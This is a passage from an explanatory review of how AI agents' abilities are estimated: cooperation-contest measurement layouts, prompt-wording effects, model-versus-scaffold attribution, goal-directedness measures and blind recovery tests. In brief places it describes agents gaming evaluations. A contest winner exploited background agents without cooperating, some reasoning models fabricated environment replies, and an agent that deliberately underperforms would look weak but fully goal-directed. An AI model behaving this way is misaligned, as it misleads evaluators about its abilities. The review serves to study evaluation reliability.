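This does not match the paper's description of base chance as the probability of success when no demands are present, which would make the first expected score 0.9. A formula that matched the description would multiply the base chance, used once, by the abilities for whichever demands are present, giving 0.9 and 0.45. The researchers also expected entries to do well when there were no demands, so they chose a prior for base chance with a mean of 0.83. But under the formula, this prior implies an average expected score of only 0.42 in those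 scenarios.

Small differences in base chance therefore produce larger differences in expected score. The estimates of base chance for the 26 entries range from 0.74 to 0.85, which corresponds to expected scores from 0.12 to 0.33 when no demand is present.

### Did the low scorers cooperate better?

Tešić and colleagues found that higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries had higher estimated abilities for following conventions and for reciprocity. The estimates for teaching, forgiveness and time pressure hardly differed between entries. They conclude that the leading entries, including several that were trained, may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

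Abilities are hard to compare because an ability's effect depends on the base chance it replaces. An ability equal to the base chance leaves the expected score unchanged, and a higher one raises it. An entry that does badly everywhere has a low base chance, so it can get a high estimated ability just by doing no worse when the demand is present. This table shows expected scores for the winner and two lower-scoring entries, calculated from the published estimates.

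| | Winner (Team 1) | Team 4, entry 17 | Team 11, entry 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.806 | 0.743 |
| Ability: conventions | 0.570 | 0.698 | 0.638 |
| Ability: reciprocity | 0.416 | 0.834 | 0.668 |
| Expected score with no demand | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Expected score with only conventions | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Expected score with only reciprocity | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Team 11's entry has a much higher reciprocity estimate than the winner, but a lower expected score when reciprocity is the only demand. Its estimate is high because demanding reciprocity lowers its score only a little, not because it scores well. Team 4's entry does have a higher expected score than the winner when reciprocity is needed, but its higher estimate for conventions brings no advantage.

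The winning team's three entries have the lowest reciprocity estimates of all 26, which fits their rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma, since those rules ignore what the partner did. But Tešić and colleagues interpret each estimate as the probability that the entry has the ability, and a 42% chance of reciprocity is an odd way to describe agents with such rules. It is safer to treat the estimates as multipliers on the score.

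The same three entries have by far the highest estimates for visiting, at about 0.98. This is above their base chance, so the model predicts that they will score better as visitors. They could do so without fitting in well with their hosts. In some of the practice scenarios, the agents visited partners who always cooperated or always cleaned the river, and a visitor can score well there by taking advantage of such partners.

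### What does a high base chance mean?

A high base chance is weak evidence that an entry did well by avoiding cooperation. In a scenario with two of the seven demands, five of the seven factors are the base chance. If Team 11's entry kept its own abilities but had the winner's base chance, its expected score in that scenario would rise by about 80%. Base chance therefore largely measures how well an entry scores in general, so we should expect high scorers to have high base chances.

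A scenario with no demands in the model may still require cooperation. The researchers dropped six demands, including defence, flexibility and being a resident, because these were not associated with lower scores. An entry that was good at these would do well in scenarios that need them, and the model would count that success as base chance.

Demands that didn't go with lower scores were dropped because a demand is supposed to make a task harder. That is reasonable if everything else is equal, but the scenarios came from four different games. A demand that occurs mostly in a game where entries score well can go with higher scores even though it makes that game harder. An irrelevant tag can go with lower scores because it occurs mostly in a hard game. Choosing demands by their correlation with scores can therefore remove real demands and keep irrelevant tags.

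An agent's reciprocity estimate could depend on how well it plays particular games. In the 22 practice scenarios, all the partners described as reciprocators are in Clean Up or the Prisoner's Dilemma. Trivedi and colleagues had earlier fitted a layout to eight entries with the four games included as demands, and the winner was the worst of the eight at the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its low reciprocity estimate in the later analysis may partly reflect how badly its rules suited that game. The later layout has no term for the game, so it cannot separate low reciprocity from poor play in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

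Dropping duplicate tags also leaves some ability names uncertain. Exactly the same scenarios were tagged with time pressure, partner choice and ostracism, so the ability called "time pressure" could equally be any of the three, or a mixture. The same is true of teaching and sanctioning.

The main evidence that the winner scored high without cooperating well therefore comes from its rules, the videos and the background agents' points. These are more direct than the ability estimates.

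### Did the model predict new results?

Tešić and colleagues compared the layout with three methods that predict scores from the demands without estimating abilities: linear regression, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and TabPFN (a neural network for tables of data). They measured accuracy on held-out results with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average score. XGBoost and TabPFN were slightly more accurate than the layout, which did about as well as linear regression. All four beat that baseline for most entries, but not for a few of the weakest.

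For several entries, none of the methods predicted well. The researchers interpreted an entry's ability profile only if the layout's R² was above 0.25, which is a sensible precaution against relying on a model that does not fit. But the cut-off can also exclude good cooperators, because it would reject an entry that coped equally well with every demand. If all of an entry's abilities equal its base chance, its expected score is the same in every scenario, so the demands explain none of the variation in its scores and R² is close to 0. An entry that was bad at reciprocity could still pass the cut-off easily.

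Nearly every held-out score also came from a scenario the model had already been fitted to, which made the test easier, as with the arena tasks. Most entries had 816 scores, 16 for each of the 51 scenarios, and the researchers used 653 of them for fitting. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, they must have divided individual scores, not whole scenarios, between the fitting and held-out sets.

*REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, gives a similar example from medicine, where all the samples from one patient should go in the same set, either training or test, because splitting them makes the results look too good. The researchers may have added a smaller problem by choosing the demands by their correlation with scores. They seem to have calculated those correlations before splitting the data, and *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based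 Science* (2022) lists selecting features on training and test data together as a common error.

The methods received each scenario's demands but not its identity, which limits how well they can memorize individual scenarios' scores. But if only one scenario has a particular combination of demands, a flexible method like XGBoost can learn that scenario's average score and predict it. The layout is less able to do this because it has only seven abilities and a base chance to adjust. Its R² is therefore decent evidence that the seven demands capture some of the differences among these 51 scenarios, but weak evidence that the layout would predict scores on a new one.

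The earlier layout had a fairer test because Trivedi and colleagues used one average score per scenario for each entry, so the held-out scenarios were new to the layout. Its mean squared error was 0.025, lower than the 0.042 from predicting the entry's average but higher than the 0.012 from XGBoost, which learned from all eight entries together. This suggests that a layout can predict new scenarios to some extent, although each test set had only about five scenarios per entry. It isn't evidence that the later version can do the same, because that version uses different demands and leaves out the games.

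### Designing a better contest

Tešić and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems, including how few scenarios test some abilities. They suggest treating the game as a source of bias in future models, but say they had too little data to do so here. They also note that the demands that went with higher scores may represent important abilities. For future contests, they recommend clearer demands that don't duplicate each other, appear in more scenarios, and ideally are associated with lower scores.

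That last recommendation would be safer if organisers compared scenarios within the same game. For reciprocity, they could run Clean Up with background agents that clean only if others do, and again with background agents that always clean. The difference in an entry's scores would give some evidence of how it handles reciprocity, separately from how well it plays Clean Up.

The organisers had expected teams to submit trained agents, and had not planned for an entry like the winner, whose hand-written rules exploited the difference between its own agents and the background agents. They also noted that ranking the entries separately on each game would have shown that the top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in others, and that the final scenarios may have been too similar to the practice ones. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios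 Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor contest, which used language-model agents and again tested them on unseen scenarios.

Trivedi and colleagues also recommend measuring the effect on the background agents. A layout could include the background agents' points as a second result for each scenario. The agents that eliminated their neighbour in Territory would still get credit for winning land, but not for cooperating.

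## How are prompt wording, tools and effort kept apart from ability?

Some things that change an agent's score are not abilities. A language model may pass a question in one wording and fail it in another, fix a software bug with one set of tools but not with another, or work carefully on a small task and carelessly on a large one. The arena layout's bias term allowed for a preference for one side, and its noise term allowed for unexplained exceptions. But a noise term can't correct for something that shifts most of a model's scores in the same direction.

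### Ability plus the effect of the wording

In a paper that first appeared in September 2025, Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to state a "theory of capability", an account of what ability at a task is and how it produces the scores. Evaluators who report an average score already rely on such a theory, because they treat ability as average performance on the benchmark's questions and everything else as random error that cancels out. Jo and Wilson consider this fairly reasonable for people but not for language models, whose results shift systematically with the prompt wording, the text-generation settings and the earlier conversation.

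They therefore add a term for the wording to four kinds of model:

| Theory | Expected score on a question |
|---|---|
| Classical test theory | ability on that question + wording effect |
| Item response theory | logistic(ability − difficulty) + wording effect |
| Cognitive diagnosis | chance of success given the skills mastered + wording effect |
| Skill network | the same, with skills that depend on one another + wording effect |

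A model's ability cannot be separated from the effect of prompt wording using its results alone. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time in wording A and 50% of the time in wording B. In classical test theory, its ability could be 60%, with wording effects of +10 and −10 percentage points, or it could be 70%, with effects of 0 and −20 points, and both predict the same results.

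Jo and Wilson assume that the effects of wording average to zero over natural wordings. Under that assumption, the model's ability is 0.6 if wordings A and B are equally common, and 0.68 if nine people in ten would use A. The assumption is therefore closer to a definition of ability than to a fact about the model, and other definitions are reasonable. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities might define ability by the best wording, because a determined user would search for it. The model's ability would then be 0.7 or higher.

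Most benchmarks have only one wording for each question. This would matter less if the wording effects cancelled out across questions, but the same people or program usually write all the questions, so the wordings share a style. Jo and Wilson suggest generating several wordings of each question. With enough of them, the estimate approaches the model's ability plus the average effect of the generated wordings. They conclude that the error from this average effect shrinks as the generated wordings get closer to natural ones, but getting closer only lowers the upper bound on the error.

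Their formulas can also predict impossible scores. If a model has a 0.95 chance of success and a helpful wording adds 0.10, the expected score is 1.05. The arena layout avoided this problem by adding its left-right effect to the margin inside the logistic function, which keeps the prediction between 0 and 1.

### How much the wording matters

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks. Four were simple word tasks, such as deciding which of two words has more letters. The other four involved judging causes, recommending films, checking whether arguments are valid and spotting sarcasm. Each model answered every question 20 times in the original wording and 20 times in varied wordings, some of which also changed the order of the answer options.

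A model's accuracy on a task differed by up to 15 percentage points between the original wording and the average of the varied ones. The direction depended on both the model and the task. On rhyming words, one Llama model scored lower with the original wording than its average across the varied ones, while a Qwen and a Gemma model scored higher. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the wording by adding the same amount to every model's score. The wording can also change rankings, as it did on judging causes, where the smaller Gemma model beat the larger one in the original wording but lost to it in the varied wordings.

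Jo and Wilson also report that results on a single question typically deviated from that question's average by 10 to 50 points. This is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording, because they seem to have tried each wording only once. If so, each result was either 0 or 100, and a model that passed half the time in every wording would deviate by 50 points even if the wording had no effect. The shifts in accuracy on whole tasks are better evidence because they average over many questions.

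In a smaller test, the scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shifted by roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and by somewhat more on GPQA. The newest models are probably steadier, but the results of *Humanity's First Exam* suggest they are still not fully consistent.

The choice of theory affected the estimates too. Jo and Wilson's cognitive diagnosis model could explain poor film recommendations only by lowering its estimate of social reasoning. Their skill network included an extra skill, world knowledge, and attributed many of the failures to it, so its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. Both models used the same answers, and the evaluators had drawn up both lists of skills. Jo and Wilson conclude that evaluators should say what a higher score should mean, which sources of variation they held fixed or averaged over, and whether their findings hold under another plausible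 theory.

For an evaluator on a budget, they recommend at least three wordings of each question, and more for the questions whose results vary most. They advise against repeating the same wording many times, because random variation in a model's answers averages out across many questions anyway.

### Dividing success between the model and its software

An AI agent is usually a language model inside a scaffold, a program that sends the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. If an agent fails, the cause may be the model, the scaffold or the way they interact.

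In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues tried to measure the contribution of each. They ran three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B) in two scaffolds. The tasks came from eight scientific domains and included identifying ions in a solution and running molecular simulations. In one scaffold, the model wrote its reasoning and tool requests as a single text. In the other, it requested tools in a structured format. The researchers gave every agent the same tools but varied how fully they described them.

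They first estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning in each domain by applying item response theory to separate sets of questions. They then used these estimates to predict success on the tasks:

chance of success = logistic(z)

z = level + knowledge slope × knowledge + reasoning slope × reasoning + scaffold effect + other effects

The other effects include how detailed the tool descriptions are and how difficult each task is. Ríos-García and colleagues compared eight versions of this formula. The versions differ in which parts can vary with the domain and with scope (how wide a search the task requires).

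| Version | What can vary |
|---|---|
| M1 | no interactions between the parts |
| M2 | level, by domain |
| M3 | level and both slopes, by domain |
| M4 | scaffold effect, by domain |
| M5 | scaffold effect, by scope; level, by domain |
| M6 | level, by domain and scope |
| M7 | level and both slopes, by domain and scope |
| M8 | level, by domain and scope; both slopes, by domain |

M7 was chosen because it best predicted results left out of the fit, as estimated by a shortcut that avoids refitting the model for every result. In M7, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and the tool descriptions for 0.1%. In a separate breakdown, knowledge and reasoning together accounted for 45.2% (90% highest-density interval 41.4% to 48.8%). The scaffold's share varied little across the eight versions of the model, and in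 every version the scaffold, the tool descriptions and the type of task together accounted for less than 4%.

The study is good evidence that the choice among these three models mattered much more than the choice between these two scaffolds. But a share of variance depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers included. Both scaffolds were simple loops that differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions. If the gap between them had been five times as large, the variance due to the scaffold would have been 25 times as large, and its share would have risen from 1.5% to about 28% with the same models. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that they left out more elaborate scaffolds, such as those with separate planning stages or several cooperating agents. Their conclusion that better scaffolds alone can't repair the agents' reasoning therefore goes beyond what this comparison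 can show.

Some of the variance attributed to the models may also be due to faults that a better scaffold would fix. GPT-OSS-120B produced malformed responses in 41% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and neither scaffold had a way to repair them. If the scaffolds had repaired these responses, GPT-OSS-120B might have passed more tasks with the same knowledge and reasoning ability.

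None of the eight versions lets the scaffold's effect differ between language models. If a scaffold helped one model and hurt another by the same amount, its estimated effect could be zero. The researchers' own records suggest that this could happen. Two experts who labelled the steps in 773 runs marked 100 syntax errors by GPT-4o in the free-text scaffold and 20 in the structured one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they marked 3 tool misunderstandings in the free-text scaffold and 31 in the structured one.

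The evidence that reasoning in particular drives success is weaker than the 41.4% makes it seem. For each combination of domain and scope, M7 fits a level, a knowledge slope and a reasoning slope. Because the data cover only three language models, these three numbers could match almost any differences between the models, even if the ability estimates were wrong. The priors only partly prevent this. It is safer to read the 45.2% as the share that depends on which language model the agent uses, for whatever reason.

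### When each model has its own scaffold

Public leaderboards include many more scaffolds, but developers often submit a model in only one of them. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analyses results from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, with this formula:

agent's ability = model's part + scaffold's part + effect of the particular pair

The model accounts for 53% of the variance in ability between agents, the scaffold for 38% and the particular combination of the two for 9%. Ríos-García and colleagues' figure of 1.5% for the scaffold was a share of a total that also included differences between tasks. When only the model and the scaffold are counted, the scaffold's share in their results is still only about 3%. The scaffold's share is larger on the leaderboard, most likely because the scaffolds there vary much more.

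But the split between 53% and 38% is uncertain, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a model and a scaffold appear only together, their results show only the sum of their effects. Partial pooling divides that sum according to assumptions about how much models and scaffolds usually vary. Most of the direct evidence comes from the 18 models that ran in more than one scaffold.

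A benchmark that runs every model in one common scaffold can be used to check whether the model's part of a score has been separated from the scaffold's. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which 38 language models ran in a scaffold called Terminus 2 and, on average, in about two others. The model's part, estimated from all the runs, had a correlation of 0.97 with ability estimated from the Terminus 2 runs alone. Some of this agreement was inevitable because the full data include the Terminus 2 runs. *Model or Scaffold?* reports a stricter check that estimates the model's part without the common scaffold, and the correlation was still 0.95. Adding the model's and scaffold's parts therefore seems to work well for ranking models, even though some model-scaffold pairs do better or worse than the sum predicts.

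### Fixing one component

An evaluator can avoid the statistical problem by giving every agent the same component. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this to measure how well AI models choose and interpret experiments in AI research. Normally, a model with good ideas can do badly because its code has bugs. Here, the model under test is the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and draws conclusions from the results. A separate agent, the Coder, writes and runs all the code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 and isn't told whether the Researcher is a model or a person.

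Jaffe and Sherburn block the Researcher from running experiments itself or reading the Coder's code. Two other language models check the messages between the two, one in each direction, to keep the roles separate. For comparison, 24 human experts attempted the eight tasks with the same Coder and the same limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor.

The score, called a multiplier, is the computing time the best expert on a task needs to reach a result, divided by the time a model needs to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Everyone used the same Coder, so differences in coding ability can't explain this lead.

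This design doesn't need a formula for combining coding with the choice of experiments, or an estimate of the Coder's ability, but its results still depend on the Coder. If the Coder tended to botch unusual experiments, a Researcher that proposed simple ones would have an advantage. Jaffe and Sherburn note that changing the Coder, the tasks, the budget or the human baseline could change the multipliers. The design also doesn't show how well a model would do if it had to write its own code, which matters to someone planning to use the model alone.

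TasteVal tries to get the most effort out of each model but doesn't measure effort. Nearly all the reasoning models ran at their highest reasoning setting, and the Researcher's own thinking did not count towards the computing budget.

### Measuring how much of its ability an agent uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure effort separately from ability. They define goal-directedness as how far an agent uses its abilities to achieve the goal in its instructions:

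goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-use return − random return)

The return is the agent's result on the task, such as the height of a tower it builds. The random return is the average result of acting at random, and the full-use return is what the agent would achieve if it made full use of its measured abilities. Suppose an agent builds a 17 cm tower, when acting at random would give 15 cm on average and full use of its abilities would give 19 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (19 − 15) = 0.5.

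A weaker agent that can build at most a 17 cm tower would have a goal-directedness of 1 if it also built one that high. The two agents have the same result, but only the first fell short of what it could have done. A value above 1 would mean that the evaluator had underestimated the agent's abilities.

The tasks involve three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. An agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging repeated readings reduces the error. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.8 cm for one reading and 0.2 cm for the average of 16.

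| Task | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text |
| Combined | do all of this without being given the heights |

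To estimate the full-use return, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on subtasks, such as estimating the height of a single block, and used the results in a simulation. For the first task, the simulation takes the true heights of a set of blocks and adds to each an error drawn from the model's errors on the subtask. It then picks the two blocks with the largest estimates and records their true combined height. If the blocks are 9, 8 and 7 cm high and the errors are −0.2, −0.7 and +0.6, the estimates are 8.8, 7.3 and 7.6. The simulation therefore picks the first and third blocks and gets 16 cm instead of the possible 17. The average over 10,000 simulations is the full-use return.

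For the other tasks, the simulation also uses how many arrangements the model could think of, how accurately it compared them, and how reliably it chose and built the best one.

### What the models of early 2025 did

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They excluded reasoning models because the ones they tried often made up the environment's replies. The results are therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but they show how the measure works.

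Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially on information gathering and the combined task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

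The goal-directedness score compared how well a model did a task with how well its subtask results predicted it would do. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as predicted, so their scores were high. GPT-4o scored lower because it was almost perfect at building a given arrangement but no better than other models at the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable trait.

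A model might also do worse on a long task because it loses track of a long conversation. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so conversation length did not fully explain their lower scores on the full task, although it did seem to affect Gemini 1.5 Flash.

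Effort also depended on the prompt's wording. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with the encouraging prompt, its return was well below what it would have achieved by fully using its abilities. An evaluator who averages over wordings to estimate ability may therefore also be averaging over levels of effort.

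### Low effort on the subtasks

The measure assumes that an agent makes full use of its abilities on the subtasks. If it doesn't, the evaluator underestimates its abilities and overestimates its goal-directedness. Suppose an agent could build a 19 cm tower by measuring carefully, but is equally careless in the subtask and the full task. The simulation uses the agent's careless estimates and predicts a 17 cm tower. The agent builds a 17 cm tower and scores 1, although the correct score is 0.5.

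This is a realistic worry. In one subtask, Gemini 1.5 Flash only had to estimate the height of one block and could take unlimited measurements, but it stopped after three. Everitt and colleagues also use the number of measurements on this subtask as an alternative measure of goal-directedness, which makes sense only if effort varies there too.

They acknowledge a milder form of the assumption, that subtasks need less goal-directedness than full tasks, and argue that their results support it. The results show that many models made less use of their abilities on the larger tasks, but not that any model made full use of them on the subtasks. The measure is therefore better at detecting a drop in effort between small and large tasks than at detecting low effort in general. For example, an agent that deliberately did badly on both kinds of task would appear weak but fully goal-directed.

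An evaluator could reduce the problem by fixing the effort, for example by supplying 20 readings of each block and asking only for an estimate. Another option is to record effort directly. Jo and Wilson propose a model for this, adapted from models of how long people take to answer:

log(computation used) = task's usual amount + sensitivity × agent's tendency to deliberate + effect of hardware and settings + error

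The computation could be the amount of reasoning the agent writes before it answers. Jo and Wilson have not tested this model. A large amount of computation also does not always mean effort towards the goal. For example, Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement.

### Reading the agent's own map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues instead examined the agent's internal representations to see whether its mistakes made sense given what it appeared to believe. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, and its task was to find its way through a grid with walls. It received the whole grid as text, so it didn't have to explore or remember anything.

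The researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The decoded maps were about 70% accurate. These maps usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but were much less reliable about walls. For each move, the researchers then worked out the best options on the true grid and on the decoded map.

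On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map, though this fell to 37.4% in the most maze-like grids. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often a wrong move would fit an inaccurate map by chance. In an open grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so chance matches could be common. At every grid size, the agent's moves also fitted the true grid slightly better than the decoded map, which suggests that the agent used information the probe had missed. The researchers also changed the internal activity in single layers at the points in the text where the probe had read it. The agent's moves stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't establish that the decoded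 map caused those moves.

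## How do we know the estimates are right?

Nobody can observe an agent's true object permanence, so evaluators have to check their estimates indirectly, in three main ways.

In a recovery test, the evaluator invents agents with known abilities, simulates their results, and checks whether the model recovers those abilities. Prunty and colleagues did this with 20 synthetic agents. A good result means that the tasks and the model can identify the abilities if agents work as the simulation assumes, but it doesn't show that real agents work that way.

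In a prediction test, the evaluator holds back some of a real agent's results and checks whether the model predicts them. If it does, the profile captures something about how the agent behaves on tasks of that kind. The abilities may still be misnamed, because a wrong explanation can predict the results as well as the right one.

The evaluator can also compare the estimates with independent evidence, such as the agent's source code, a separate test of one ability, or the effect of deliberately changing the agent. This is the most direct way to check the estimates' validity, meaning whether a number called "object permanence" measures object permanence, but such evidence is scarce.

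### A blind test with invented agents

Burden and colleagues split into two teams to run an unusually strict recovery test. Team A specified 30 synthetic agents and generated their results. Team B built a measurement layout and inferred each agent's profile without seeing the specifications, so it could not adjust the layout to fit the answers. Both teams knew the tasks, which came from O-PIAAGETS, a battery of object permanence tests in the Animal-AI arena.

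They used 2,188 tasks, of which 586 require object permanence:

- **Cup tasks (359):** A reward drops behind one of three screens, and the agent has to climb the right ramp to reach it. It can't climb back out, so it only gets one guess.
- **Grid tasks (191):** The reward falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor.
- **Chick tasks (36):** These are based on an experiment with day-old chicks. A reward rolls away and the lights go out. When they come back on, the reward is behind a screen, and the agent has to work out where it went.

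The other tasks are controls in which the reward stays visible, and basic tests of moving around, climbing ramps and avoiding lava.

Team A's agents were rules for passing and failing, not programs that moved around the arena. There were four kinds:

| Kind | Agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | passes half the tasks at random |
| Achilles heel | 11 | has object permanence, but usually fails if there is lava |
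| Context-specific | 12 | has object permanence only in cup tasks |
| Fraudster | 2 | lacks object permanence, but goes to where it last saw the reward |

### The layout for object permanence

Team B's layout has seven abilities, a left-right bias and a noise term. Three of the abilities are for ramps, platforms and lava, and each is simply the chance of coping with that obstacle:

ramp performance = ramp ability if the task has a ramp, 1 if it doesn't

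The abilities for covering distance and seeing small rewards work as in the earlier arena layout. The last two are memory and object permanence, and performance on object permanence depends on both:

memory performance = logistic(memory ability − time hidden)

object permanence performance = memory performance × logistic(object permanence ability − hiding places × time hidden)

In the formula in the paper's main text, object permanence performance is 1 if nothing hides the reward. The appendix instead uses the longest time in the battery, 4 seconds, for every task. The layout multiplies the performances for object permanence, navigation and vision, then mixes in the noise.

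Unlike Prunty and colleagues' synthetic agents, Team A's agents did not follow the formulas used to analyse them. This made the test harder but more realistic, since nobody knows the right formula for a real agent.

### How well Team B did

Team B wrote a short description of each agent from its estimates. Burden and colleagues judged that about 75% of these descriptions were correct.

Agent 6 is one of the successes. It passed 95% of the tasks without lava and 10% of those with it. The layout estimated its lava ability at 0.08 and its abilities for ramps and platforms at 0.99 or more. The layout also worked well for agent 2, which passed half the tasks at random. It estimated this agent's noise at 0.98, and its estimate of the agent's visual ability stayed almost as uncertain as the prior, which is appropriate because random results contain no information about vision.

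The 75% figure depends on which agents Team A invented. Team B identified all five reference agents and most of those with an Achilles heel. But it only partly understood the context-specific agents, and both fraudsters fooled it. With ten fraudsters instead of two, the figure would probably have been much lower.

Burden and colleagues also compared the estimates with the true abilities, after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the root-mean-square error for each ability. The last column covers the 13 agents that Team A built only from features in Team B's layout.

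| Ability | All 30 agents | 13 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The error for object permanence was less than half as large for those 13 agents, so most of that error came from agents whose behaviour depended on something missing from the layout. The errors for vision and memory were no smaller.

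These errors are hard to judge without a baseline. Suppose 27 of the 30 agents could handle ramps perfectly and three could not handle them at all. Someone who guessed 0.9 for every agent, without seeing any results, would have an error of 0.30. So the error of 0.38 for ramps is not obviously better than guessing, though the error of 0.13 for object permanence is probably better.

### Agents that imitate an ability

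The two fraudsters, agents 15 and 16, always go where they last saw the reward. This works in the cup and grid tasks because the reward disappears at its hiding place. It fails in some of the chick tasks, where the reward keeps moving after the lights go out and the strategy leads the agent into lava.

Team B concluded that both agents had object permanence. The layout's estimates were at the top of the scale, 50 ± 1.5 for agent 15 and 50 ± 1.4 for agent 16. The agent that passed every task also got 50 ± 1.4, so Team B could not tell from the narrow posteriors that anything was wrong.

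One reason is that few tasks could expose the trick. The 36 chick tasks that require object permanence make up only 1.6% of the battery, and the layout predicted a higher failure rate than that even for the agent that passed everything. The layout's Brier score for that agent was 0.022, so the chance of failure it predicted must have averaged at least 2.2%. Agent 15's failures were therefore few enough to look like ordinary slips.

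Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. Adding the trick to the layout as another way to pass would probably help more. If ten of the chick tasks expose the trick, an agent that has object permanence and passes 95% of such tasks would fail all ten about once in ten trillion tries, while agent 15 would fail them every time. The results contained overwhelming evidence against object permanence, but the layout included no alternative explanation that the evidence could support.

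Evaluators can only add tricks they have thought of, so it is useful to compare the predicted and actual pass rates for each kind of task. An agent that passes nearly everything but repeatedly fails the same few tasks would stand out, even if the evaluator didn't know why it failed them.

### A wrong profile that predicted well

Agent 23 is the agent mentioned earlier whose object permanence was limited to one kind of task. It could solve the basic navigation tasks and all the cup tasks, but failed everything else. (According to the paper's main text, it passed 10% of the other tasks, but the table of specifications lists that rule under agent 24.) Team B described it as having low object permanence and trouble with platforms.

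The cup tasks were the only hidden-reward tasks without platforms, so the closest the layout could get to "fails unless it is a cup task" was "fails if there is a platform".

The substitute also predicted very well. On held-back tasks, the layout's Brier score for agent 23 was 0.012, compared with 0.250 for predictions based on the agent's average, even though the layout misdescribed the agent. Across all 30 agents, the layout predicted better than the average for 21, equally well for four and worse for five, including both fraudsters.

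An evaluator would need cup tasks with platforms to catch the mistake, where the layout would predict failure but agent 23 would pass. This matters because a developer who believed the profile might spend months training the agent to handle platforms and see no improvement.

Several other agents had milder versions of the problem. Agent 8 usually failed if a screen was bright green, but the layout did not include colour, and the estimates showed a slight weakness with lava. Agent 17 had a poor memory, and its estimated object permanence was too low because the layout makes object permanence depend on memory.

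Bayes' rule divides probability only among the explanations in the model. If the right explanation is missing, its share of the probability goes to the closest substitute, and more results of the same kind raise the substitute's probability further. A recovery test can reveal this only if the simulated agents include some that the model was not designed for.

### Predicting language-model agents in the Concordia contest

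Nobody has a specification of a real agent's abilities to compare the profile with, so evaluators usually check how well the profile predicts the agent's results. For many entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics, layouts predicted results better than the agent's average score did, and Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings helped predict results on new benchmarks. Smith and colleagues describe less encouraging results from the Concordia contest, held in late 2024.

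Twenty-five teams submitted agents that negotiate and cooperate in text. All the agents used the same language model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so the teams competed only on the scaffold around it. The agents faced unfamiliar partners in 14 new scenarios from five settings: a reality show, friends choosing a pub, haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, and villages negotiating an alliance.

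Before the contest began, the organisers had tagged each setting with the cooperative abilities it should need. Smith and colleagues then fitted a layout to each agent's scores, using only the tags that went with lower scores. They also included the setting and whether the agent was in the majority or the minority. This improved on the final Melting Pot analysis, which had no term for the game.

On held-out results, the layout predicted about as well as linear regression and worse than XGBoost. All three generally did better than always predicting the agent's average score, but for some agents all three did worse. Smith and colleagues therefore showed profiles only for agents whose R² was at least 0.35, a stricter cut-off than the 0.25 in *Beyond the high score*.

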